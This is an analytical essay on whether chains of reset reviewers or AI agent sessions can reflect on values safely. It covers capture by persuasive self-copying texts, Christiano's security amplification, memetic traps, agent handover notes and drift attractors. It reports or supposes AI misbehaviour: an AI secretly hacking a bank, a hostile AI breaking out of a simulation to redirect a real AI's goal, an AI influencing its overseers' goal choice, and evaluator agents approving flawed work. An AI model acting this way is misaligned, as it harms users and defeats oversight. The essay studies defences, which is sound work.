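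## Can a persuasive text or a hostile program take over the chain?

Besides accidents and shared opinions, a text that persuades reviewers to copy it can spoil a chain's notes. Suppose the hospital's fourth reviewer becomes convinced that only years of life matter and writes, "Every day we reopen this question costs lives. Copy this paragraph to the top of your notes." A reviewer who believes the paragraph will copy it, and one who has doubts may copy it to be safe, so it can reach the seventh reviewer whether or not it is true.

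Capture is the takeover of a chain by a text or idea that spreads because it is persuasive. It can happen without anyone intending it, because reviewers choose what to pass on and choose some texts more often than others. If a careful argument has a 95% chance of surviving each handover and a stirring one has a 99% chance, then after 100 handovers the careful argument has a 0.6% chance of still being in the notes and the stirring one has a 37% chance. Truth affects these figures only if reviewers can recognise true texts and prefer to pass them on.

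*Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), a study of how messages change as they travel through social networks, suggests that people may also be more likely to repeat what surprises them or fits their existing beliefs. It mentions an online meme that had more than 470,000 reposts and over 100,000 variants. With that much variation, the most contagious version can arise without anyone designing it.

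In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) observed this kind of selection among AI systems. They passed texts through chains of 100 fresh sessions of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each session received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts. When a text contained competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. In a news article about library renovations, about nine of 26 details survived on average, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Hedges, quotations and attributions tended to vanish, while the main names and places stayed. Human readers then rated the transmitted texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. Human reviewers might do better than these language models, which were working under an instruction that encouraged omissions. But the experiment shows that a text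 can become more convincing as it loses the details a reader would need to check it.

### What a reset protects

If a text turns Tuesday's reviewer into a fanatic, the reset keeps her fanaticism from carrying over to Wednesday's reviewer. But he starts with her notes, and if they contain the text, it can make him a fanatic too.

In Griffiths and Kalish's model, a conclusion passed on without its reasons fades because later reviewers return to what they believed before. A full argument can persuade each new reviewer again. Passing on the reasons for a finding therefore helps to preserve it, but also gives misleading arguments more chances to spread.

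Resets can make such an argument more dangerous, because they also remove the people who rejected it. Suppose it convinces one newcomer in twenty. Someone who works alone will probably reject it the first time and remember why. In a chain of 125 one-day turns, every reviewer sees it for the first time. If they react independently, the chance that it convinces at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹²⁵, or 99.8%. If a good rebuttal beside the argument reduces the risk per reviewer to one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 12%. One convinced reviewer may be enough to take over the chain, since she can delete the rebuttal before the next reviewer arrives.

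Restored copies of one person would not react independently. If Leake's Cindy rejects a text one morning, she will probably reject it every morning. But the notes keep changing, so she keeps seeing new wordings, and one that convinces her once is likely to convince her again.

### Christiano's small messages

Christiano considers this danger in *Universality and security amplification*, for groups of copies who answer questions together, as in HCH. He imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies could cope with that, because several are very unlikely to feel it at once. But if a clever argument convinced one copy to sabotage the work, ten copies who read the same argument would all become saboteurs. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, and security amplification as combining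 people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

His proposal is to show each person only very small messages. A person can pass on a longer text without reading it. To interpret a sentence, one copy of the person might look at a single word while others work out how the words fit together, so nobody reads the whole sentence. A phrase that would make any copy misbehave would have no effect if no copy ever saw more than one word of it.

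Christiano measures the complexity of a message by how unlikely someone is to produce it when choosing messages at random by methods that are not deliberately malicious. If μ(Q) is the probability of getting message Q, then:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

In base-10 logarithms, a message that turns up once in 100 million tries has a complexity of 8. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 12. If the group can break every question into pieces with a complexity of 8 or less, nobody will see an attack. A group whose members are themselves groups of this kind should be even harder to attack.

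Splitting a question makes it simpler only if each piece could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if questions split into 16 pieces, someone who sees one piece should have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original question.

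Christiano also proposed checking that small messages are safe by having people search for attacks. One person writing a test message every 30 seconds can produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people can produce two million. He suspected that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random messages looks feasible. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ messages to contain no attack, but fairly unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰.

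These messages are very small. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable, so the same range allows more words, and one reader of Christiano's work estimated that 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of it. A reviewer with a one-day turn could read more than 100,000 words. Short turns therefore provide almost none of the protection Christiano had in mind, and a designer who wanted it would have to give up notes in their usual form.

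Arguments are harder to make safe than phrases, because someone eventually has to judge whether they work. Christiano suggested dividing this task too, so that one person considers only whether a sealed conclusion follows from two sealed premises. An argument that relies on a trick in one step might then fail. He could imagine a false argument that still convinced him after he reviewed how it had persuaded him, and then reviewed that review, but he found it very hard to think of an example. He thought passing so many checks would strongly suggest that the argument deserved to convince. He later added that this way of dividing work could not succeed on its own.

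### What small messages take away

Dai replied that, as with translation, the restriction also removes knowledge people need to judge well. He applied this to corrigibility, which here means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Someone who sees only ten words of a request can't tell what the user would object to.

Christiano gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't understand that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than corrigibility, since the AI was not trying to escape correction, and he thought a capable AI would probably avoid it. But if the restriction makes this kind of ignorance more common, it could lead to more harm of this kind, however the failure is classified.

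Christiano's essay contains a case in which dividing the work causes harm even though everyone works honestly. One person answers "What does the user want?" and another finds the best behaviour according to that answer. The second person treats a guess about the user's values as final, and the best plan for achieving those values may include stopping the user from interfering. In discussion with Dai, Christiano proposed asking what one should do given a best guess about the user's values. That question leaves room to learn more and accept correction, but somebody has to know that the wording matters. Christiano wrote that he expected this to go well only because he expected progress in the theory of corrigibility.

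Christiano accepted that his proposal replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common messages. A table of the overseer's responses to those messages could replace the overseer. Christiano hoped that enough lookups in the table could still produce sophisticated reasoning. Dai asked what advantage the group would have over an AI trained directly on the outside expertise the group would need.

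Some informal evidence suggests that small pieces can be enough. Christiano described playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about a picture that the judge cannot see. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then support this with claims about lines and angles. If the debaters narrow the dispute to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But the game works because a pixel can settle the dispute, and no such fact can settle how the hospital should weigh years of life against equal chances. For such questions, Dai's objection seems decisive against limits of a few words. It does not rule out a limit of several pages, which would let reviewers keep most of their judgement but provide much less protection.

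### Exploration lets viral ideas in

A chain that refused to consider new arguments could avoid many dangerous ones, but it would learn very little. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo that Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center wrote in January 2024, examines this conflict for a whole civilisation. Neyman wants most people to consider a good value system at some point, which requires something like a duty to listen to new proposals. He also wants them to avoid traps, which are value systems that have more than a 50% chance of permanently converting anyone who considers them and are at most 1% as good as what that person would reach through perfect reflection.

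Neyman thinks such traps probably exist because he sees no strong connection between how contagious a value system is and how good it is. A value system can persist by forbidding its followers to consider any other. A superintelligent AI could also search for contagious ideas by testing them on simulated people.

Each argument the reviewers read raises both the chance that the chain meets the insight it needs and the chance that it meets a trap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new argument has a 2% chance of being the insight and a 0.5% chance of being a trap. A chain that examines 20 arguments has a 33% chance of meeting the insight and a 10% chance of meeting a trap. With 100 arguments, the chances rise to 87% and 39%.

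Resets help protect the chain, because a conversion that would be permanent in an ordinary person lasts only until the end of a reviewer's turn. To take over the chain, a text or program has to persuade one reviewer to write its idea down, and the written version then has to persuade the next reviewer. Some ideas that could convince one person for life may not spread this way.

Neyman suggested screening arguments before people see them. An AI would simulate a person considering an argument and look inside the simulated brain to see why the argument convinced them. It would flag the argument if it had exploited a flaw in the brain instead of giving good reasons. Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, thought this unlikely to work. He argued that the range of possible values is too large for anyone to list in advance all the valid ways to justify a value. Even very general rules for recognising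 a good justification would be too numerous to list. The designers would have to explore possible rules, and exploring widely would let in viral rules, just as it lets in viral arguments.

A strict filter would keep out many contagious ideas, but also any good argument that works in an unfamiliar way, while a loose one would let both through. Soto's objection makes a complete solution by filtering look doubtful, though a filter might still catch crude manipulation.

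### Hostile programs inside the hypothetical world

Readers of Leake's QACI proposal raised both kinds of takeover. They suggested that strange ideas might spread until they controlled the whole network of hypothetical users. Leake agreed that this could happen and had no answer to it, but thought it unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

The other possibility was a hostile AI. In one commenter's scenario, somebody in the hypothetical world builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI realises that it is in a simulation, breaks into the channel that carries Cindy's answer and sends back an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible, which the real AI then adopts as its goal. Leake replied that one would have to hope this never happened on any of the hypothetical days. Leake thought that having a thousand Cindys check one another probably wouldn't help, because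 the hostile AI could hack them.

The commenter imagined this happening many turns into the chain, but each of Cindy's hypothetical days begins on the same morning, so her world does not grow older as the chain gets longer. If a rival laboratory was five years from building a dangerous AI on the real day, it is still five years away on Cindy's millionth day. An outsider's AI is a serious threat only if it was already nearly ready on the real day, so designers could reduce the risk by choosing an early date and a short turn.

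Software that Cindy hands down in her notes is different, because it can keep growing. Suppose she uses the command for very large calculations to search billions of alignment plans, keeping those she and her successors find convincing. The search might return a good plan, or a text that is unusually good at convincing Cindy. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano raises a similar possibility for his groups, where patterns that spread are under selection and some might become powerful agents with goals of their own. He thought that applying his methods to the group as a whole would probably solve this, but wrote that he found the subject confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

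In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's formalisation, a participant worried that an AI could influence the hypothetical people who define its goal, without any physical contact. These people may use their idealised computer to simulate the AI. If they base their answer on what the simulated AI does, the real AI has a reason to behave in whatever way would lead them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve.

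Another participant called this a reverse AI box problem. An AI box is meant to keep an AI in, but here the people inside must keep the AI out. The hypothetical process should take no input from the AI and return its result blindly. This seems a sound rule to begin with, but Christiano replied that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. In a chain, one reviewer would have to decide when to do this, relying on notes she did not write. A captured chain might make that decision too early.

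### Reviewers who know they are hypothetical

Cindy can tell from the file that her day is hypothetical, and knowing this may change how she behaves. It could be useful, because she does not need to answer her email or save money and can give the whole day to the question. But she may also feel free to be reckless, since nothing she does to the people around her will have lasting consequences in her world.

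She also has a personal interest in the answer. One commenter asked what would happen to the hypothetical Cindys when the process ended, and suggested that the AI could save them and let them live in the good future they had helped create. Leake, speaking as a possible user, did not mind these deaths if they improved the chance of saving the world, and added that an AI could recompute the lost people later. A user who valued her own survival more might write a goal that prioritized rescuing every copy of herself, and with thousands of copies, this could leave everyone else considerably worse off.

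Cindy might also wonder who is running the calculation. If she suspects that a distant intelligence has staged her day, she may try to please it or bargain with it instead of answering the question. Leake is confident that some people would behave sensibly, but this does not fully answer the worry, because a person's behaviour on the first day doesn't reliably predict what she will do after reading the notes. A note containing the argument "you are not real, so your scruples don't matter" relies on something Cindy knows is at least partly true. After each reset, the next reader of that note has had only a few hours to get used to her situation.

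Real volunteers don't have this problem. Even a volunteer who pretended to be hypothetical for a day would expect to go home in the evening, whereas a hypothetical reviewer may doubt that she will.

### How good are the defences?

Keeping every rebuttal next to the claim it answers takes little effort and gives a fresh reader the reply they would otherwise not know about. None of the relay experiments with people tested this. Related experiments suggest that rebuttals will not survive unless a rule protects them. People who passed on information about triclosan lost reassuring statements faster than alarming ones, and Ghafouri and Ferrara found that weaker but valid considerations disappeared from their AI chains. An archive that nobody may edit would preserve the rebuttals, but also the dangerous text, which a reader might find more persuasive than the reply.

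Independent chains protect against chance capture, as they do against accidents, but only while they stay separate. If each of five chains has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least three are captured is about 0.9%. If the chains read one another's notes and the idea always spreads to every reader, the chance that all five are captured is 41%. Comparing separate chains won't expose an idea that almost every reviewer finds irresistible. In the triclosan experiment, comparing the chains would have revealed the lost facts more readily than the shared alarm.

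Neyman describes a case in which a hundred designs for reflection run in parallel, each governing part of the universe, and only ten reach good values. A majority vote would pick the wrong values, but those governing the parts might trade with one another, each giving up what they care about least. Neyman suggests that good values could then end up 90% satisfied everywhere. This depends on the other ninety being willing to trade, which is hard to assume of groups whose values won by spreading themselves.

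The people with a veto would see the conclusion but not the argument for it, so the argument couldn't mislead them, and they would react to a monstrous proposal with ordinary revulsion. Suppose that ten chains in a hundred are captured, and that the vetoers reject nine of those ten conclusions and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Captured conclusions fall from 10% of the total to 1.4% of those that remain, but a fifth of the sound conclusions are lost. These would tend to be the surprising ones, as abolition might have been in a slave-owning society, and surprising conclusions are the main reason to reflect for so long.

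Only arguments support this defence, and it works badly if the conclusion is a long mathematical formula, as in QACI. Vetoers would have to judge a description of what the formula does, and a captured reviewer might have written that description. Neyman's memo mentions a possible remedy, the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement to someone without revealing the information behind it. Alice could prove to Bob that her value system has some property they both want without exposing him to the system. They would first have to turn a property such as "leaves people free to change their minds" into a precise mathematical statement.

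Limits on length and format make some attacks harder. A form with separate spaces for claims, evidence and objections, and no space for instructions to the reader, would have stopped the hospital's self-copying paragraph as originally worded. But a short attack fits within any reasonable limit, and a tight limit leaves less room for rebuttals. Christiano spent part of a summer trying to divide programming work so that nobody saw the whole, and became more hopeful about the approach. That exercise did not test whether people working this way could resist an attack.

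He suggested choosing a simple idea and testing whether a group can make good decisions without any member encountering it, even when somebody designs the inputs to force it on them. Researchers could run a similar test with a chain of volunteers. They could plant a persuasive but false argument in the first notes and count how many turns it survives with a rebuttal attached, without one, and under a strict word limit.

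## Can AI systems stand in for the reviewers?

A 500-turn chain of people needs 500 different volunteers. With four-hour turns at $50 an hour, one answer would cost $100,000, and testing any defence against capture would take several chains. An AI system can be reset in seconds between turns. Short turns also make it easier to collect enough human examples for the AI to imitate.

### Whose judgement would it be?

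An AI stand-in could predict what one particular person would write, imitate people in general, or write down its own opinion.

To predict Cindy, the user in Leake's story, developers would need many records of her at work. But the real Cindy remembers her earlier turns, so they would have to give her a new question each time to see how she thinks when she starts fresh. Even with those records, they might struggle to tell her individual way of thinking from noise. Individual differences were also hard to tell from noise in the data that Evans and colleagues collected.

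Training an AI system to imitate a blend of many people requires less data from each person than training it to imitate one individual. In a discussion of the Relay Game, one participant thought that developers could get enough training data only for the blend. Another found the idea worrying, and expected that most people who gained enormous power would accidentally destroy themselves and possibly everyone else. They hoped to be an exception, but would not have trusted the person they had been five years earlier.

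A stand-in that blends many people's views may not have stable views either. If half the ethicists in the training data want to save the most years of life and half want equal chances, the stand-in might argue for one in one session and the other in the next. Resetting it would then be more like bringing in a different reviewer than restoring the same one.

The AI's own opinion is the easiest to get, but it is the least connected to what people would conclude, because it depends on how developers trained the system. Researchers could run a human chain and an AI chain for a few turns and compare the notes, but close agreement over one turn would not guarantee agreement over many. If a stand-in has an independent 99% chance of matching the human reviewer in every important respect on each turn, its chance of matching throughout a 100-turn chain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

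### Agents that restart from notes

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools, already work in chains of sessions. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, developers can end the session and start a new one with only the information in the files. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as calling this the core challenge of long-running agents.

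Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares an agent's sessions to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the software that runs an agent and supplies its instructions.) In Anthropic's solution, the first session sets up a progress log and a list of everything the finished program must do. For a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the list had more than 200 items, all initially marked as failing. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress, then leaves tidy code and an updated log.

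OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives its coding agent, Codex, stricter rules for writing notes. Codex must treat the reader as a complete beginner who has only the project's files and the plan. The plan must define every technical term and contain four regularly updated records: progress, surprises with evidence, decisions with reasons, and lessons learned. OpenAI reports that a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* also recommends decision notes to prevent oscillation. Such notes might help with the endless reversals that HRH could not rule out, because a reviewer who can see why an earlier panel abandoned a procedure is less likely to restore it by accident.

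Notes also need to record failures. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes an agent that spent several days writing software to predict the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its progress file was supposed to list failed approaches and the reasons they failed, because otherwise later sessions would try them again. A sample entry gives a method for solving equations, the reason it did not suit the problem, and its replacement. A short entry like this could save a later session hours of work.

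The longest of these projects suggests that work can accumulate over many resets. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents worked as a team on shared files rather than in a single chain, but most sessions began with work left by other sessions. The human players in the Relay Game were far less successful, though they also had much less time and weaker tests.

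### What goes wrong at the handover

Anthropic's early agents tended to attempt too much at once. A session would run out of context halfway through a feature and leave it undocumented, so the next session had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time fixing the program. Later in a project, a new session might see how much already worked and declare the job finished, much as an overconfident Cindy might stop the chain too early. The list of failing items made the agents less likely to do this, but nobody can write such a list for a question about values.

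Some models also stopped early because their own turn was ending. In a 2026 account of building apps, an engineer at Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which a model hurries to finish as it approaches what it believes is the limit of its context window. Resets, which start a fresh agent from structured notes, stopped this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation so that the same agent can continue, was not enough. The behaviour had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer could drop the resets and rely on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

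OpenAI has also worked on making resets unnecessary. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a model that OpenAI described as its first trained to work across several context windows through compaction. These developments weaken the case for resets as a way to keep a coding agent productive. But the developers judged the agents by whether the software worked, so the results don't show whether a model that reflects on values for a long time becomes attached to a theory.

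Both resets and compaction discard details that may matter later. *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to know which details future turns will need, and that irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures. Anthropic therefore stores a complete log of each session outside the context window, where entries can only be added. An agent can reread the events leading up to a particular moment. The log is close to the uneditable archive that a chain of human reviewers would need.

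A scheduled process can also edit AI agents' stored memories. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced one called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memories. Developers can let it change the memories automatically or approve each change first. Approving each change would be safer in a chain of sessions about values, since one misleading edit could influence every later session.

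Some people also want to train the model on selected notes. One commenter argued that Claude cannot grow from a regret as a person can, because whatever it resolves in one session disappears, and a written reminder is a poor substitute for a real decision. Another replied that a little training on the right notes would mostly solve this. But that training would change the model that every later session starts from, so a reset would no longer restore the original reviewer or remove any drift it had learned from the notes.

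### Judging work without a test

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback around the agents. He writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones until he added stricter checks. Mishra-Sharma's agent could compare its results with established software, but for a while it tested its program with only one set of physical assumptions and missed errors that other assumptions would have revealed.

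Adding agents did not remove the need for a good test. When Carlini's 16 agents tried to build the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. He solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an existing compiler, so that each agent could look for different bugs in the rest. The hospital's reviewers have no trusted existing answer to rely on for most of the moral question while they check the rest.

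Anthropic's engineer also asked agents to design websites, a task closer to the problem of values because quality is partly a matter of taste. Agents praised their own designs even when a person could see they were mediocre. He had a separate agent judge the websites on four criteria: overall design, originality, craft and usefulness. Training examples with detailed scores brought its judgements closer to his own. Making a separate judge sceptical was much easier than making the designer critical of its own work, but the judge was not reliable at first. When it tested software, it sometimes found a real fault and then reasoned its way to approving the work.

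Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds before levelling off, though the engineer regularly preferred a middle design to the last one. Someone building a reflection chain might therefore compare notes from several stages instead of accepting the final set. The wording of the criteria also affected the work unexpectedly. For example, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the websites look more alike. The engineer could see this and decide whether he liked the result, but in a chain about values the criteria would be moral views, so a reviewer who follows them may only confirm what whoever wrote them already believed.

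### How long a turn can an AI fill?

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. By May 2026, the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

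On some tasks, then, an AI system can do work that would take a person a full one-day turn. The horizon measures the person's working time, and the AI may finish much faster. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate. A chain that needed seven successful turns, each with an independent 50% chance, would succeed less than 1% of the time. Later turns could repair some failures, but only if somebody or something noticed them.

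The tasks are mainly in software, where a grader can check the result. No comparable measurement exists for questions about values. A 16-hour horizon in programming does not mean a model can usefully spend 16 hours deciding how to ration a treatment.

### Drift in long conversations

Developers ran into drift in long conversations soon after chatbots reached the public. In February 2023, some users of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot reported hostile or strange replies. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model and limited each one to five exchanges, after which users had to clear it and start again. It soon relaxed the limit. These forced resets were a response to drift, but current agents can work coherently for much longer.

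Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025) describes conversations between two copies of Claude that were given little instruction. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and most went on to gratitude and spiritual themes, sometimes ending in symbols or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations from tests that gave the models particular tasks or roles.

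An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Reaching one is weak evidence that reflection has converged, as the Claude conversations show. Both speakers were the same model, each reply prompted more of the same, and nobody outside the conversation disagreed. If discussions of the hospital's question drifted into cosmic gratitude from every starting point, we would learn about Claude's habits and very little about rationing. A reset would interrupt the conversation, but a summary full of gratitude might restart the drift.

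### Texts passed from model to model

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) looked for attractors in chains of 50 language-model sessions. Each session received the previous session's text, and all sessions in a chain followed the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The experiment used 20 starting texts and six models, with five chains for every combination of text, model and instruction, or 1,800 in all.

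The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

end = I + s × start

Here I and s are numbers estimated from the data. If s is between 0 and 1, running the chain repeatedly would move the property towards the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. A text that starts at 0.9 ends the first chain at 0.66 and the next at about 0.56, while one that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34 and then to about 0.44. Both are approaching 0.5, so the starting text matters less each time.

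Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. The instruction "continue" produced the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest, which suggests that more freedom allows more drift. Reviewers need a lot of freedom to think for themselves, so "rephrase", the safest instruction for copying a text, would make them useless for reflection.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. The measure covered rude and disrespectful language, so the drop was usually an improvement. But reviewers sometimes need harsh words to describe a cruel proposal. If "this rule leaves disabled patients to die" gradually becomes "this rule raises concerns about access", a fresh reviewer may not feel the revulsion that is supposed to stop her. Ghafouri and Ferrara's results on AI chains make this more plausible, because human readers found the transmitted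 texts had less emotional force than the originals.

A short test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In one comparison by Perez and colleagues, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step but much more toxic text after nine. The models are now old, and larger ones did not all behave alike, so the particular attractors may be out of date, but the method is still useful. Researchers could, for instance, measure how strongly a chain about values favours equality and whether notes from opposite starting points converge. Griffiths and Kalish's finding that chains return to shared priors is a reason to expect convergence, although Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do.

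Instructions can make a chain of AI agents pass on a message more faithfully than it otherwise would. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an experiment in which 15 agents had been told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". It tested the chain with that instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be inaccurate. The paper concluded that the high fidelity in earlier work came from the prompt and was not a natural feature of AI societies. The instruction is a flaw in a study meant to imitate human rumours, but someone who wants notes to survive can use it. Accurate copying would also preserve any mistakes in the notes.

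The format of the notes may matter as much as the instruction. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy collapsed within five stages. It also describes work in which agents exchanged compact messages with comparable accuracy and up to 72.7% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The second result came from single exchanges, and researchers disagree about whether strict formats make models reason worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that earlier studies of model chains had not measured how well knowledge of a task survives handovers when researchers know the task's true rules. The compiler project shows that such knowledge can survive well enough to produce working software, but not how much was lost at each handover.

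### Would ending a simulated reviewer wrong her?

A simulation that predicts Cindy very accurately might have to be so detailed that it has experiences. A chain of 10,000 one-day turns would then create 10,000 people who each remember waking up that morning and stop existing in the evening. The discussion of QACI includes three replies: store the simulated people, recompute them later, or accept the loss.

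Storing the copies of Cindy would make the end of a turn more like dreamless sleep than death, if somebody eventually woke them. That would require the chain to produce a goal that values them and the AI to carry it out. If the project failed, they would stay on a disk or be lost with it. If it succeeded, 10,000 women would awkwardly remember the same home and family, though most might still prefer a new life to none. Storage also wouldn't undo the distress of a copy who had suffered during her day.

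Recomputing saves the storage space, because an exact simulation that starts from the same conditions will produce the same person again. However, to recover Cindy as she was that evening, the AI would have to rerun her day, including any distress she felt. To recover the 5,000th Cindy, it would also need the file she received, so it must either have kept the notes or rerun the 4,999 earlier days. The possibility of rerunning the day doesn't help her. If it were enough, nobody could wrong a simulated person by deleting her as long as a record of the starting conditions survived.

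Accepting the loss, as Leake was willing to do, is easier to defend because each simulated Cindy remembers agreeing to the plan. But she might change her mind partway through the day, when she has no way to leave, and the other people in her simulated day never agreed to the plan.

The number of those people could decide the matter. If the chain raised the chance of saving eight billion people by one percentage point, the expected gain would be 80 million lives, compared with 10,000 endings for Cindy. But if each simulated day included everyone in the world in enough detail for them to have experiences, 10,000 days would end 80 trillion lives. A defender of the scheme therefore needs simulations that include almost everyone else in too little detail to have experiences, and these may predict Cindy less accurately.

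The harm of short turns also depends on why ending a copy is bad. Perhaps Cindy loses only a day of memories, like someone with amnesia, because the original Cindy lives on. The loss then depends on how long each copy has existed. In the earlier example, which needs 1,000 hours of useful work, four-hour turns would lose 2,000 hours of experience, twice as much as one unbroken simulation. But if every ending is as bad as a death, however short the turn, the chain does the harm of 500 deaths instead of one. On this view, short turns are much worse for the reviewers, even though they protect against drift.

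The best way to avoid the problem is to estimate Cindy's conclusions without simulating her in detail. But finer questions may require more detailed models, and nobody knows how detailed a model must be to have experiences. An AI that is unsure of its goal might avoid detailed simulations anyway, since it is relatively easy to guess that Cindy would dislike the creation and deletion of thousands of people.

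We also don't know whether language models have experiences. If they do, a model would be easier to store than Cindy, because a developer who keeps the model and the full log can reopen an old session with the same text in its context window. It is much less clear that reopening the session would benefit the model.
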